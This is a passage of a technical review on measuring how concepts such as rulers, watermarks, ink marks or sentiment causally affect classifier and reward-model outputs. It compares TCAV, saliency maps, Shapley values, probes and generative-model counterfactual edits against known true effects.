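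Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, ranked concepts for three networks by TCAV and by the effect of blacking out the part of an image that shows the concept. The rank correlation, which would be 1 for identical rankings, was between 0.19 and 0.32 for photographs of faces and between 0.03 and 0.12 for photographs of objects and scenes. Part of this disagreement may come from the blackout measure, since blacking out a mouth removes more than a smile. The comparison also favours the paper's own method, which works by hiding regions too. Tokas and colleagues also note that choosing different example images changes the concept vector, and therefore the TCAV result, even though the model's outputs stay the same.

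### Pixel saliency

A saliency map scores each pixel by its importance to one prediction. The simplest kind uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as a pixel's value changes slightly. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline, often a black image, to the real image, then multiplies each pixel's total by the difference between its real and baseline values.

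Most attribution maps don't suffer from confounding among concepts the way ConExp does because, as Goyal and colleagues note, an image's pixels fully determine the output. Integrated Gradients takes the difference between the output for a photograph and the output for a black image and divides it among the pixels. However, the share assigned to a ruler's pixels need not equal the change in output when someone paints out the ruler. Maps also show locations rather than concepts, so we can't tell from a bright patch on a lesion whether the lesion's colour, texture or border matters.

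Saliency maps may also highlight parts of an image simply because those parts stand out visually. *RoentMod* (2025), a paper on a method for editing chest X-rays, cites studies in which saliency maps stayed almost the same after researchers replaced the model's learned weights with random ones.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with 4,800 pictures each of cats and dogs. They trained networks on three versions of the data. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first version, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. The networks trained on the first version learned to use the watermark as a shortcut. They ranked a random dog above a random cat with probability 0.92 on similar test images, but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals.

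They then applied five attribution methods to test images with and without the watermark and measured how much importance the methods assigned to the watermark area compared with the whole image. Whether the test image had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in this measure, while whether the watermark had been a clue to the class during training explained at most 3%. An edge-detection filter with no access to the networks produced similar importance maps.

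The maps may have been right about some of the networks without the shortcut. The networks trained without watermarks performed slightly worse when half of the test images had one (0.87 instead of 0.90), so the watermark disturbed their predictions. But a map of absolute importance can't show whether the watermark merely disturbs a network's predictions or is a clue the network learned to use. Pasting the watermark onto clean images could distinguish the two, because in a network with the shortcut it should push the scores consistently towards "dog".

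### Shapley values and the choice of distribution

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. For a prediction, a feature's Shapley value is the average change in the model's expected output when that feature is added to those already known, taken over every possible order of adding the features. There are two common ways to calculate the expected output when only some features are known. The conditional version averages over inputs that share the known values. The interventional version sets the known features and draws the rest from the whole dataset, ignoring any correlation between the known features and the rest.

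Suppose that a classifier outputs 1 for a photograph with a bicycle and 0 for one without. Half of the photographs have a bicycle, and so do 90% of those with a car. For a photograph that contains both, the two versions give these results:

| | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Expected output, nothing known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected output, car known | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Expected output, bicycle known | 1.0 | 1.0 |
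| Expected output, both known | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Shapley value of the car | 0 | 0.2 |
| Shapley value of the bicycle | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The conditional value for the car is ½(0.9 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.2. This value is positive because the car is evidence of a bicycle, even though the classifier does not use the car.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the conditional version confuses observing a feature with setting it, and that the interventional version is the right one. The theory behind SHAP, a popular software package for calculating Shapley values, favors the conditional version, but parts of SHAP used the interventional version as an approximation to it. This led other researchers to try to make the approximation more accurate, which Janzing and colleagues consider a mistake.

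Other researchers want features like the car to receive credit. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls this disagreement the "indirect influence" debate. Someone auditing a lending model for racial discrimination may want race to receive credit if the model uses postcodes as a substitute for it. Merrick and Taly find it paradoxical to credit a feature when changing it doesn't affect the output. Both versions also have practical problems. The conditional version requires a model of how the features are related. The interventional version combines feature values that don't normally occur together, so it tests the classifier on inputs unlike its training data.

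*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats the interventional and conditional versions as answers to different questions and recommends that researchers state which one they use. The interventional version suits debugging, and the conditional one suits questions about what a feature predicts in the observed data. The case for the interventional version is strong when the question is whether the explained model responds to a concept, because a concept the model ignores gets a value of zero.

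Even an interventional Shapley value is not the effect of changing one concept. Suppose either a ruler or a black frame is enough to change a prediction from 0 to 1, and a photograph has both. Removing only the ruler doesn't change the prediction, because the frame is still there. But measured against a photograph with neither, the ruler and the frame each have a Shapley value of 0.5. If the prediction were 1 only when both were present, removing either would lower it by 1, but the Shapley values would still be 0.5 each. When the features are pixels, another difficulty is that setting pixels is not the same as setting a concept.

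*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers an alternative that intervenes on features but also counts their indirect contributions. This method resembles estimating the total effect of a concept, such as the effect of gender through department in the model of violence against nurses, though it still divides the prediction among the features.

### A concept that the model encodes but does not use

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a concept from a model's activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain information about the concept, but the later layers may not use that information. In the example with the coloured bars, a probe on the colour unit would be right every time, even though the output depends only on orientation. The linear separator in TCAV is a probe, so the method also needs the directional derivative.

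A probe can succeed even if the layer doesn't encode the concept. If 90% of the green bars in a dataset are vertical and 90% of the red ones are horizontal, a probe for colour can reach 90% accuracy by reading only orientation. A linear probe can also miss a concept that the network encodes nonlinearly. A better way to test whether the network uses a concept is to change the activations and see whether the output changes. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025), which investigates shortcuts in text classifiers, describes methods that do this.

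### Can explanations reveal an unknown shortcut?

An investigator may not know which shortcut to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help in this situation. Their models sorted hand X-rays into five stages of growth, knee X-rays by grade of arthritis, and dog photographs into ten breeds. To create shortcuts, they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a background blur to the training images of one class, such as children before puberty.

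They confirmed the shortcuts by intervention. They took images with no artifact that the model did not assign to the chosen class, added the artifact, and measured the fraction that switched to that class. This estimates the probability of sufficiency. They classified models with a rate above 0.85 as shortcut models, and models with a rate below 0.1 for every artifact and class as normal.

They tested four kinds of saliency map (plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation) by comparing each map with an ideal one that highlights only the artifact. On their similarity scale, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. The ranges cover the four methods:

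| Images with the artifact | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, shortcut models | 0.65–0.81 | 0.47–0.76 | 0.71–0.88 |
| Tag, normal models | 0.46–0.61 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.73–0.81 |
| Blur, shortcut models | 0.13–0.21 | 0.13–0.31 | 0.29–0.35 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but they also highlighted it when the model didn't, often almost as strongly. They mostly missed the blur. Four years later, Clark and colleagues found the same kind of false alarm in their watermark experiment, which used a different artifact and partly different methods.

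TCAV produced fewer false alarms. It detected the tag and the stripes when the investigators tested for those concepts, but it did not detect the blur. When they tested only medically relevant concepts, such as the wrist or particular finger joints, scores did not differ significantly between shortcut and normal models. So TCAV is little use for finding a shortcut that nobody has thought of. Methods that discover concepts automatically might help. But the segmentation step of one such method, ACE, isolated the tag in only 25% of the images and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

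Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some saw explanations and others saw only predictions. Among participants who had not been warned about possible artifacts, the median rating for a shortcut model was 4 with predictions alone and 3 with SmoothGrad, TCAV or a list of influential training images. The explanations made these participants more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. Among participants who had been warned, only the TCAV group rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

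An earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues, which Yeh and colleagues describe, gave a similar result. Fifty people judged whether a classifier relied on the object in a picture or on its caption. With saliency maps, 52% were right, about the rate expected from guessing, while with TCAV scores people were almost always right.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objected that explanations may contain information that people can't see. For each artifact, they trained 100 shortcut models and 100 clean ones on simple computer-generated shapes. They then trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of model apart by their explanations and tested it on held-out models. With maps from Integrated Gradients, its accuracy was between 0.72 and 0.83 on one dataset and at least 0.98 on the other, compared with 0.5 for guessing. On the second dataset, accuracy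 was just as high for images that had no artifact and belonged to a class unconnected to it.

Cardozo and colleagues also tested a method that reads concepts from a model's activations, much as a probe does. Its accuracy was between 0.57 and 0.74, so what a model encodes is some, but not strong, evidence of what it uses.

These results show that shortcuts leave traces in explanations, but they don't give an investigator a way to find an unknown shortcut. The classifier learned from dozens of models with a particular artifact and dozens without it, and someone who could build those models would already know what to test. The two papers therefore differ less than their titles suggest. In Adebayo and colleagues' experiment, too, three of the four kinds of saliency map were only weakly similar (0.32 to 0.42) between shortcut and normal models on images without the tag, but an investigator with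 a single model has nothing to compare its maps with.

Results for text are also mixed. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* cites work by Bastings and colleagues, who found that the success of attribution methods depended on the type of shortcut and on the methods' settings.

### Finding concepts to test

Unlike intervention, attribution needs no edited inputs and can point to a concept that nobody had thought to test. An investigator must suspect an artifact before inserting it, and accuracy may not reveal the artifact because, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out, test images often contain the same correlations as training images. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) reports that summaries of many saliency maps revealed a shortcut that barely affected accuracy.

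In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues found that attribution maps for a horse classifier highlighted a photographer's watermark. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations for Attribution* (2025) credits them with finding such shortcuts without knowing about them in advance, by grouping similar maps. Clark and colleagues show why this evidence is incomplete. They used two versions of the same attribution method with the same settings, and their maps highlighted a watermark whether or not the network had learned to use it.

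Some attributions do track how much a model relies on a feature. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which a patch appeared on a growing share of the dog pictures in a training set. As the share grew, the classifier made more mistakes on pictures of ships with the same patch, and more of the pixels rated most important fell inside the patch.

Attribution maps are most useful for suggesting concepts to test by intervention. In the skin-lesion experiment by Mikołajczyk and colleagues, the maps pointed to both frames and rulers, but only frames had a large average effect on predictions.

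## How accurately can the effect be estimated in images?

Checking an estimate of a concept's effect requires knowing the true effect, which is unknown for ordinary photographs. Goyal and colleagues therefore used images whose generating process they controlled. For example, a program can draw the same bar in red and in green, keeping its position and angle fixed. They ran the classifier on both versions of every test image and averaged the differences, which gives the exact effect for those images. They then estimated the effect using a generative model trained on examples instead of the program, and compared the two results.

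### Two estimates from one autoencoder

Their generative model is a conditional variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two neural networks. The encoder *E* maps an image to a normal distribution, from which a short list of numbers, the latent vector *z*, is drawn at random. The decoder *D* turns *z* back into an image. Both networks also receive the class label *l* and the concept value *c*, so *z* only has to encode what they don't specify, such as the position of a bar.

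The decoder-only estimate, which Goyal and colleagues call Dec-CaCE, does not start from a real image. It takes a random *z*, decodes it once with the concept and once without, and compares the classifier's outputs:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[f(D(z_i, C=1, l_i)) - f(D(z_i, C=0, l_i))\right]$$

The encoder estimate, EncDec-CaCE, starts from a real image *x*<sub>i</sub>. It encodes the image, decodes the result with the concept value flipped, and compares the new image with the original:

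$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\left[f(x_i) - f(D(z_i, 1-c_i, l_i))\right], \qquad z_i \sim E(x_i, c_i, l_i)$$

The sign *s*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the original has the concept and −1 if it doesn't. Only this estimate can give the effect for a particular photograph, or for a chosen group such as those the classifier gets wrong. But it compares a real image with a redrawn one, so any blur the decoder adds counts as part of the concept's effect. The decoder-only estimate compares two images that both come from the decoder.

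Both estimates hold the class label fixed while the concept changes, which adjusts for confounding between the label and the concept, but they don't adjust for unlabelled features. If towels appear wherever a certain object does but have no label, the decoder may learn to draw the two together.

### Coloured bars

The simplest dataset is the one with the coloured bars. Goyal and colleagues made several versions of it, varying how often the bars of each orientation were red, and trained a small network on each. The table gives the effect of red, as opposed to green, on the score for "horizontal":

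| Share of horizontal / vertical bars that are red | True effect | ConExp | Decoder-only estimate | Encoder estimate | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.000 | 0.213 | 0.000 | 0.021 | 0.766 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.585 | 1.000 | 0.592 | 0.304 | 1.000 |
| 98% / 2% | 0.476 | 0.987 | 0.491 | 0.262 | 0.967 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.395 | 0.699 | 0.444 | 0.041 | 0.968 |

With the 60/40 split, the network did not respond to colour, and the bias formula for ConExp accounts for almost all of the 0.213. If the two orientations are equally common, 60% of the red bars and 40% of the green bars are horizontal. A network that responds fully to orientation (*b* = 1) and not at all to colour (*c* = 0) should then have a ConExp of 0 + 1 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.20. The formula also works for the 99/1 split. If colour and orientation together account for the whole score, *b* is 1 − 0.585 = 0.415, and the ConExp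 should be 0.585 + 0.415 × 0.98 = 0.99.

The decoder-only estimate is always within 0.05 of the true effect. The encoder estimate recovers only about half of the effect in the 99/1 and 98/2 datasets and almost none of it in the 99/50 dataset, where an investigator who saw only the estimate of 0.041 would conclude that the network ignores colour.

A possible explanation is that in the 99/50 data, vertical bars are red as often as green, so the network trains on many examples of both. Horizontal bars are nearly always red, and the network may misclassify a rare green one as vertical. In that case, recolouring a horizontal bar would change its score by 0.79, recolouring a vertical bar would not change its score, and the average effect would be 0.395.

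The encoder estimate measures this effect by turning red horizontal bars green. Only 1% of the horizontal bars in the data are green, so the VAE saw few examples of them in training. The encoder may also have stored some of the redness in *z*, even though it receives the colour separately. The decoder would then draw a reddish bar when the label is green, and the classifier's score would hardly change. The decoder-only estimate may have done so much better because its *z* is random rather than encoded from a particular red bar.

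The good result for the 60/40 split doesn't show that the encoder estimate works when colours are better mixed. The true effect there is zero, and a model that never changed the colour would also have produced an estimate near zero.

### Objects pasted into bathrooms and showers

For more natural images, Goyal and colleagues used an existing dataset in which an object cut out of one photograph is pasted onto another. The classifier predicts the scene, and the object is the concept. When the two scenes were chosen at random, the classifier often didn't use the object because the scenes were easy to tell apart, so they chose the pair it confused most, bathrooms and showers. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50, a standard image network, to separate the two. The effects are changes in the "bathroom" score, and "features" refers to a VAE that generates the classifier's intermediate activations rather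 than pixels.

| Share of bathrooms / showers with the object | True effect | ConExp | Decoder-only, pixels | Encoder, pixels | Decoder-only, features | Encoder, features | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.077 | 0.150 | 0.069 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.056 | 0.750 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.611 | 0.741 | 0.542 | 0.566 | 0.514 | 0.423 | 1.000 |
| 98% / 2% | 0.584 | 0.711 | 0.520 | 0.557 | 0.498 | 0.376 | 1.000 |
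| 95% / 5% | 0.489 | 0.639 | 0.484 | 0.546 | 0.437 | 0.343 | 1.000 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.226 | 0.365 | 0.173 | 0.199 | 0.152 | 0.082 | 1.000 |

Both pixel estimates are close to the truth, with an average error of about 0.04, and this time the encoder estimate does not collapse in the 99/50 row. The estimates based on activations are worse, even though activations have fewer dimensions than images and should be easier to generate. The encoder estimate from activations has an average error of 0.14, slightly more than the 0.12 of ConExp, which needs no generative model. This encoder estimate errs in the opposite direction from ConExp, making a shortcut look weaker than it is.

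ConExp is too high in every row, but it ranks the five classifiers correctly. The rows differ mainly in how strongly the object predicts the scene, and a stronger association raises both the true effect and ConExp. This shared influence would be absent when comparing several concepts in one classifier, so ConExp may rank them less reliably.

The task was also easy for the VAE. Goyal and colleagues used a single object, always at the same size and in the same place, so the VAE had to learn only one patch of pixels. Its accuracy on this task is weak evidence of how well it would insert cars of different makes into different streets.

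TCAV scores are on a different scale from CaCE, so the difference between the two doesn't measure TCAV's error. A CaCE is 0 when the concept has no effect, while a TCAV score is a share of images, and random concepts tend to score around 0.5. Goyal and colleagues write that TCAV overestimates the concept's importance, but whether a score of 0.766 is an error when the true effect is 0.000 depends on how far it exceeds the scores of random concepts. A fairer test is whether TCAV distinguishes strong effects from weak ones, and it fails this test in the scene data, where it is 1.000 for true effects from 0.226 to 0.611.

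### Two diagnostic tests

Investigators working with real photographs usually don't know the exact effect, so they can't check an estimate against it. They could compare the estimates from two generative models, but a disagreement wouldn't show which one is wrong, and both could be wrong in the same way even if they agree. For example, if people with glasses in a collection of portraits are older on average, both models could learn to add a few wrinkles along with the glasses.

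Goyal and colleagues propose two checks that don't require knowing the true effect of the concept under study. One is to estimate the effect of the class itself on the score for that class, which must be large. If a VAE redraws a 3 as an 8 and an accurate classifier's output hardly changes, the VAE is not drawing recognisable digits. The other check is to estimate an effect that must be close to zero, such as that of a dummy concept added to each image at random with probability 0.5.

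Goyal and colleagues warn that an estimate can pass both checks and still be wrong, while one that fails is probably far off. ConExp, for example, passes both. For any accurate classifier, the average score for "8" is much higher on pictures of an 8 than on other pictures, so ConExp passes the test for a large effect. The dummy concept is independent of everything else, so ConExp also gives it a value near zero. The checks therefore can't detect confounding, the problem that CaCE is meant to solve. An estimator that halved every effect might also pass.

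A harder test, which ConExp fails, would use a concept that varies with the class but has no effect on the classifier's predictions, like colour in the 60/40 bars. But investigators would need to know in advance that the classifier ignores the concept, and with natural images they are usually trying to find out whether it does.

### Estimates from newer image editors

Image generators have improved greatly since these experiments. Most current ones are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture by removing the noise in steps, and many can edit an existing photograph according to a written instruction. Like the encoder estimate, they still have difficulty changing the concept while keeping everything else about the original the same. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (Rasal, Kori and colleagues, 2025) describes a trade-off between making the requested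 change faithfully and preserving the identity of the original, and presents editors that let the user adjust it. Rasal, Kori and colleagues also tried these editors on faces and medical images, but they could test them against a known causal process only on simple digits.

Penzel and Denzler (2025), in *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, extend CaCE to changes of degree. They give an editor an instruction such as darkening an animal's fur, and increase the strength *t* of the instruction step by step. Their score is the average steepness of the classifier's response over *m* steps:

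$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left|\frac{\partial f(x_t)}{\partial t}\right|_{t=t_j}$$

With only two versions of the image, this reduces to the absolute difference between their outputs, which is the size of the individual effect. Using more steps can reveal effects that comparing only the end points would miss. For example, an age classifier may raise its estimate as brown hair turns grey, then lower it as the hair turns white, because some young people bleach their hair.

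Penzel and Denzler had no exact effects to compare with, so they deliberately biased networks and tested whether their method detected the bias. They trained one network on dark cats and light dogs, another on the reverse, and a third on the unsorted pictures. The network trained on dark cats was right 93.9% of the time on pictures with the same colouring and 45.8% when the colours were swapped. When the editor darkened the fur in a picture of a dog, both biased networks changed their predictions and the unbiased one did not. However, the score was nearly the same for all three, at 0.0109 and 0.0110 for the biased networks and 0.0099 for the unbiased one. So the unbiased network also responds to dark fur, or to something else that the editor changed along with it.

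They also shuffled the order of the outputs 10,000 times to test whether the response could be due to chance. All the effects in this experiment were statistically significant, even a background effect of 0.00006. The test can show that the output depends on the strength of the edit, but not that the named concept is responsible, because the editor's accidental changes also grow with the strength.

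The bias was much easier to see in their skin-lesion experiment, which used no generative model. They blended pictures of coloured patches into ten photographs of melanomas. In the training data, these patches accompanied harmless moles. Across four architectures, the scores for networks trained with the patches were between 9 and about 500 times as high as those for networks trained without them. To study CLIP, they photographed three toy animals on a turntable. This comes close to an ideal intervention because only the orientation changes. CLIP matched the pictures to the right animal most strongly when the toy stood sideways.

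An effect measured on one photograph can also depend on when training stopped. Penzel and Denzler measured how changing the hair colour in one picture of a young person affected the prediction after each training epoch (a full pass through the data). For one architecture, the effect rose and fell sharply between epochs, although the network classified the original picture correctly throughout.

Bjøru and colleagues used StarGAN, an older image editor, on celebrity faces. Grey hair switched a classifier's label from "young" to "old" for 58% of the men it had labelled young, compared with 18% of the women, while glasses switched the label for only 0.2% of people overall. For a classifier of attractiveness, their results conflict with TCAV. Among young men rated unattractive, adding arched eyebrows changed the rating for 0.3% of those without them, and removing them changed it for 21% of those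 who had them. The TCAV scores were 0.977 for adding them and 0.011 for removing them. A difference in scale could explain why a concept with a high TCAV score rarely changes a prediction, but it doesn't easily explain why the two methods rank adding and removing arched eyebrows in opposite orders. Bjøru and colleagues suspect that correlated concepts affected the TCAV scores.

The interventional result may not be correct, though. Bjøru and colleagues checked their editor only by looking at samples, and they acknowledge that the grey-haired pictures were of poorer quality, which may have influenced the classifier. The editor and the classifier also learned from the same dataset. If two concepts usually occur together in it, the editor may change both when it is meant to change only one, and so hide the shortcut an investigator is looking for.

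Inspecting thousands of edits by eye is slow, so some researchers use another model to check them. *How Many Visual Levers Drive Urban Perception?* (2026) estimates how changes to a street scene affect a model's rating of its safety, on a scale from 0 to 10. A vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text as input, checks whether each edit is realistic, shows the same place, stays within the intended area and makes the intended change plausibly. Only edits that pass all four checks count, so the estimated effects apply to scenes that the image editor can change successfully. Comparisons with human judgements remain future work.

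Checking edits with a vision-language model may be too lenient. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) compared such a model's answers with those of detectors trained to recognise the concepts. For edits to the backgrounds of bird photographs, the vision-language model confirmed 92.5% of the changes, but the detectors found the intended background in only 53% of the edits that passed. If the other 47% changed nothing, a true effect of 0.40 would be estimated as 0.21.

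A low estimate can therefore mean that the concept has a weak effect or that the editor didn't fully remove it. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (2026) uses an editor to remove concepts from images and measures how much the concepts' importance scores change. The average change was 0.031 when real photographs defined the concept and between 0.013 and 0.016 when generated pictures did. Without a reference effect, we can't tell whether the removals failed or the importance scores are insensitive.

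Conversely, a classifier may respond to any edit at all, which control edits can test. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) edits the parts of an image that a model cites when explaining why the image is persuasive, and counts how often the model's prediction moves in the expected direction. The prediction moved that way for 66.7% of these edits, compared with 46.1% of random edits and 49.1% of visible but irrelevant ones. Both controls are close to the 50% expected by chance, so the targeted edits had an effect beyond that of editing in general. Control edits are a more realistic null test than a dummy concept because the control images have been through the same editor as the targeted ones.

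*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) has the editor reproduce the image without changing its content. In some cases, a comparison with the original still marked an object, such as a blue curtain, as different. An effect measured with this editor should be attributed to the concept only if it is larger than the effect of such a reproduction.

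Investigators can also do without a generative model when the concept is something people already add to images. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) studies models that rate edited images from 1 to 10, and measures how the ratings change when a watermark or a line of text is added. Text lowered the average rating by 1.07 points for GPT-5.5 and 0.58 for Kimi K2.5. A watermark lowered it by 0.32 for GPT-5.5 and left it almost unchanged for Kimi K2.5 (+0.02). The paper then repeats the analysis on only the images that passed two validation checks, about 50 for each combination of cue and model. All 24 effects that were significant in both analyses kept their direction, though the smaller sample is not meant to re-estimate their size.

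## When is an edit a valid intervention on the concept?

The score for an edited input minus the score for the original is the combined effect of everything the edit changed. It is the effect of the concept only if the edit meets four conditions:

- It changes the target concept and no other.
- It is specific enough to have one effect.
- It leaves no trace of its own that the model reacts to.
- The edited inputs represent the population of interest.

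Few edits meet all four, but an investigator can often find out which condition fails, and can sometimes correct for the failure.

### Changing one concept at a time

Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to reverse the sentiment of chatbot answers and change nothing else. One answer began by listing what a degree in criminal justice "is able to" do, and GPT-4o changed this to "is unable to". A reward model's score for the answer fell from 0.107 to 0.039. The edit made the answer more negative but probably also made it false, so the fall may have little to do with sentiment.

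Even a perfect editor can't change some concepts alone. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge this for mutually exclusive concepts. If midday and night are separate yes-or-no concepts, setting "night" to 1 while "midday" stays at 1 describes a photograph that can't exist. It is better to treat them as values of one concept, time of day, and to state which value replaces which, because the effect of night is defined only relative to another time of day. Suppose a classifier's average score for "street lamp" is 0.2 at midday, 0.5 at dusk and 0.8 at night. The effect of night is then 0.6 compared with midday and 0.3 compared with dusk.

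A similar problem arises when one concept is a more specific version of another. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, point out that nobody can change an object from red to blue without also changing it from some shade of red to some shade of blue. An investigator who lists "red" and "crimson" as separate concepts therefore can't remove "red" while holding "crimson" fixed.

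### Small and large rulers

Photographs that contain a ruler can differ in the ruler's size and position. Suppose that adding a small ruler at the edge of the picture raises the malignancy score by 0.05, and adding a large one beside the lesion raises it by 0.35. If half of the inserted rulers are small and half are large, the average effect is 0.20. If nine out of ten are large, it is 0.32. Two investigators could publish these different effects for "a ruler" and both be correct, because they inserted different mixes of rulers.

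A vague description does no harm if everything it covers has the same effect. Mossé and colleagues give the example of a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. Replacing a crimson object with a cyan one stops the pecking, as does replacing a scarlet object with a turquoise one, so "changing red to blue" has a single effect. They use the term "causal consistency" for the condition that guarantees a single effect. They also describe an approximate version, in which the average effect is very close to almost all of the individual effects.

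Investigators can test whether a ruler's effect depends on its size and position by pasting in rulers of several sizes at several positions and reporting the effect of each. If the effects differ, they can narrow the concept, for instance to rulers longer than the lesion, or weight each effect by how common that kind of ruler is in the photographs they care about.

### Ink on real skin

A ruler pasted into a photograph may have unnaturally sharp edges, or lighting that doesn't match the rest of the image, and a classifier may react to these flaws. One way to avoid them is to change the scene and photograph it again.

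Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) did this in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*. They photographed 130 lesions (23 melanomas and 107 harmless moles) with and without marks in gentian violet, the ink used in surgical skin markers. They then cropped the ink out of the marked photographs. The classifier was the network mentioned earlier, which was trained on more than 120,000 images and certified as a medical device in Europe. In the table, brackets contain 95% confidence intervals, and the last column is the probability that a random melanoma scores higher than a random harmless mole.

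| Photographs | Sensitivity (melanomas detected) | Specificity (harmless moles cleared) | Probability of correct ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 95.7% (79–99.2) | 84.1% (76.0–89.8) | 0.969 |
| With ink | 100% (85.7–100) | 45.8% (36.7–55.2) | 0.922 |
| Cropped to remove the ink | 100% (85.7–100) | 97.2% (92.1–99.0) | 0.993 |

These percentages correspond to 17 false alarms without ink and 58 with ink among the 107 harmless moles. With ink, the classifier also detected the one melanoma it had missed, because the ink generally raised its scores. The study included only 23 melanomas, so it provides little evidence about the effect on sensitivity.

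The marks here are real ink under the same light as the surrounding skin, so there is no pasted edge. With a digital edit, we couldn't tell whether the classifier had reacted to the ink or to the editing. Using real ink also avoids the need for a generative model, which might make the lesion look more dangerous while drawing the ink if marks and melanomas occurred together in its training data.

Two photographs of the same lesion can still differ in angle, focus or lighting. These differences are unlikely to explain 41 extra false alarms, because they would have to raise the scores consistently. Photographing each lesion twice without ink would show how much the scores vary for these reasons alone.

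The cropped photographs show that removing an artifact can give a wrong estimate of its effect. An investigator with only the marked photographs might crop them and conclude that ink lowers specificity by 51 percentage points, from 97.2% to 45.8%. Comparing marked with unmarked skin gives a drop of 38 points. The classifier raised only 3 false alarms on the cropped photographs, fewer than on the photographs that never had ink, so cropping must have done more than remove the ink. It also removed the surrounding skin and probably made the lesion fill more of the picture.

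Winkler and colleagues suggest that the classifier learned to associate ink with melanoma because many melanomas in its training images had markings. Their experiment shows that the classifier responds to ink, but it doesn't test that explanation.

### Which inputs the result describes

Winkler and colleagues marked every lesion in their sample, so the loss of 38 points is the effect of marking that sample. As with rulers, marking may affect predictions differently for the lesions that doctors choose to mark than for the rest, so a clinic that wants to know the effect of its own markings needs to test the kinds of lesion it marks.

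Editing can also produce text outside the population being studied. One chatbot response in the data that Reber and colleagues used is a question, with no clear sentiment, about whether someone wants to fold clothes so that they are always the same size or perfectly square. After GPT-4o rewrote it to be positive and then negative again, the question was about clothes that were "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". Few people would write this, so we can learn little about ordinary text from a model's response to it. Reber and colleagues look for such cases and use only datasets in which the attribute is consistently well defined. This is reasonable, but the estimated effect then applies only to texts that have a sentiment to reverse.

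### Rewriting twice

Language models also tend to correct errors in text they rewrite. Reber and colleagues tested whether a reward model's score for a film review depends on whether the review starts with a vowel. A review that began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" scored −7.6. They asked GPT-4o to make it start with a consonant, and it produced "Great to see some of my favorite stars", which scored −5.6. The difference between the two scores gives the initial vowel an effect of −2.0, but GPT-4o had also corrected the typos.

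Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators (RATE) has GPT-4o rewrite the rewrite. The second rewrite, which began "It was great to see some of my favorite stars", restored the initial vowel but not the typos. It scored −5.6, and comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero.

To see when it works, let *w* be the value of the target concept, *z* the features that rewriting leaves alone, and ξ the features that it may change, such as spelling. Assume that the score is a sum of two parts:

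$$f = A(w, z) + B(\xi)$$

Take a text with the concept, so *w* = 1, and write ξ₀ for its original spelling and other changeable features. The effect we want is *A*(1, *z*) − *A*(0, *z*). The first rewrite changes *w* to 0 and ξ₀ to ξ₁. The second changes *w* back to 1 and ξ₁ to ξ₂. The two possible comparisons are

$$\text{original} - \text{first rewrite} = [A(1,z) - A(0,z)] + B(\xi_0) - B(\xi_1)$$

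$$\text{second rewrite} - \text{first rewrite} = [A(1,z) - A(0,z)] + B(\xi_2) - B(\xi_1)$$

If ξ₁ and ξ₂ come from the same distribution, *B*(ξ₁) and *B*(ξ₂) have the same average, so they cancel when averaged over many texts, leaving the effect of the concept. The same argument applies to a text that starts without the concept, where the first rewrite adds it and the second removes it.

A single rewrite leaves an error of *B*(ξ₀) − *B*(ξ₁) for texts that start with the concept, and an error of the opposite sign for texts that start without it. If half the texts have the concept and typos are equally common in both halves, the errors cancel even without a second rewrite. Single rewriting is misleading when typos correlate with the concept.

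The derivation requires the side effects to be the same on average in both rewrites. Typo removal meets this condition because GPT-4o removes typos in the first rewrite and they stay removed in the second. But if a language model made a text 10% longer with each rewrite, the second rewrite would be longer than the first, and the estimate would include any effect of length.

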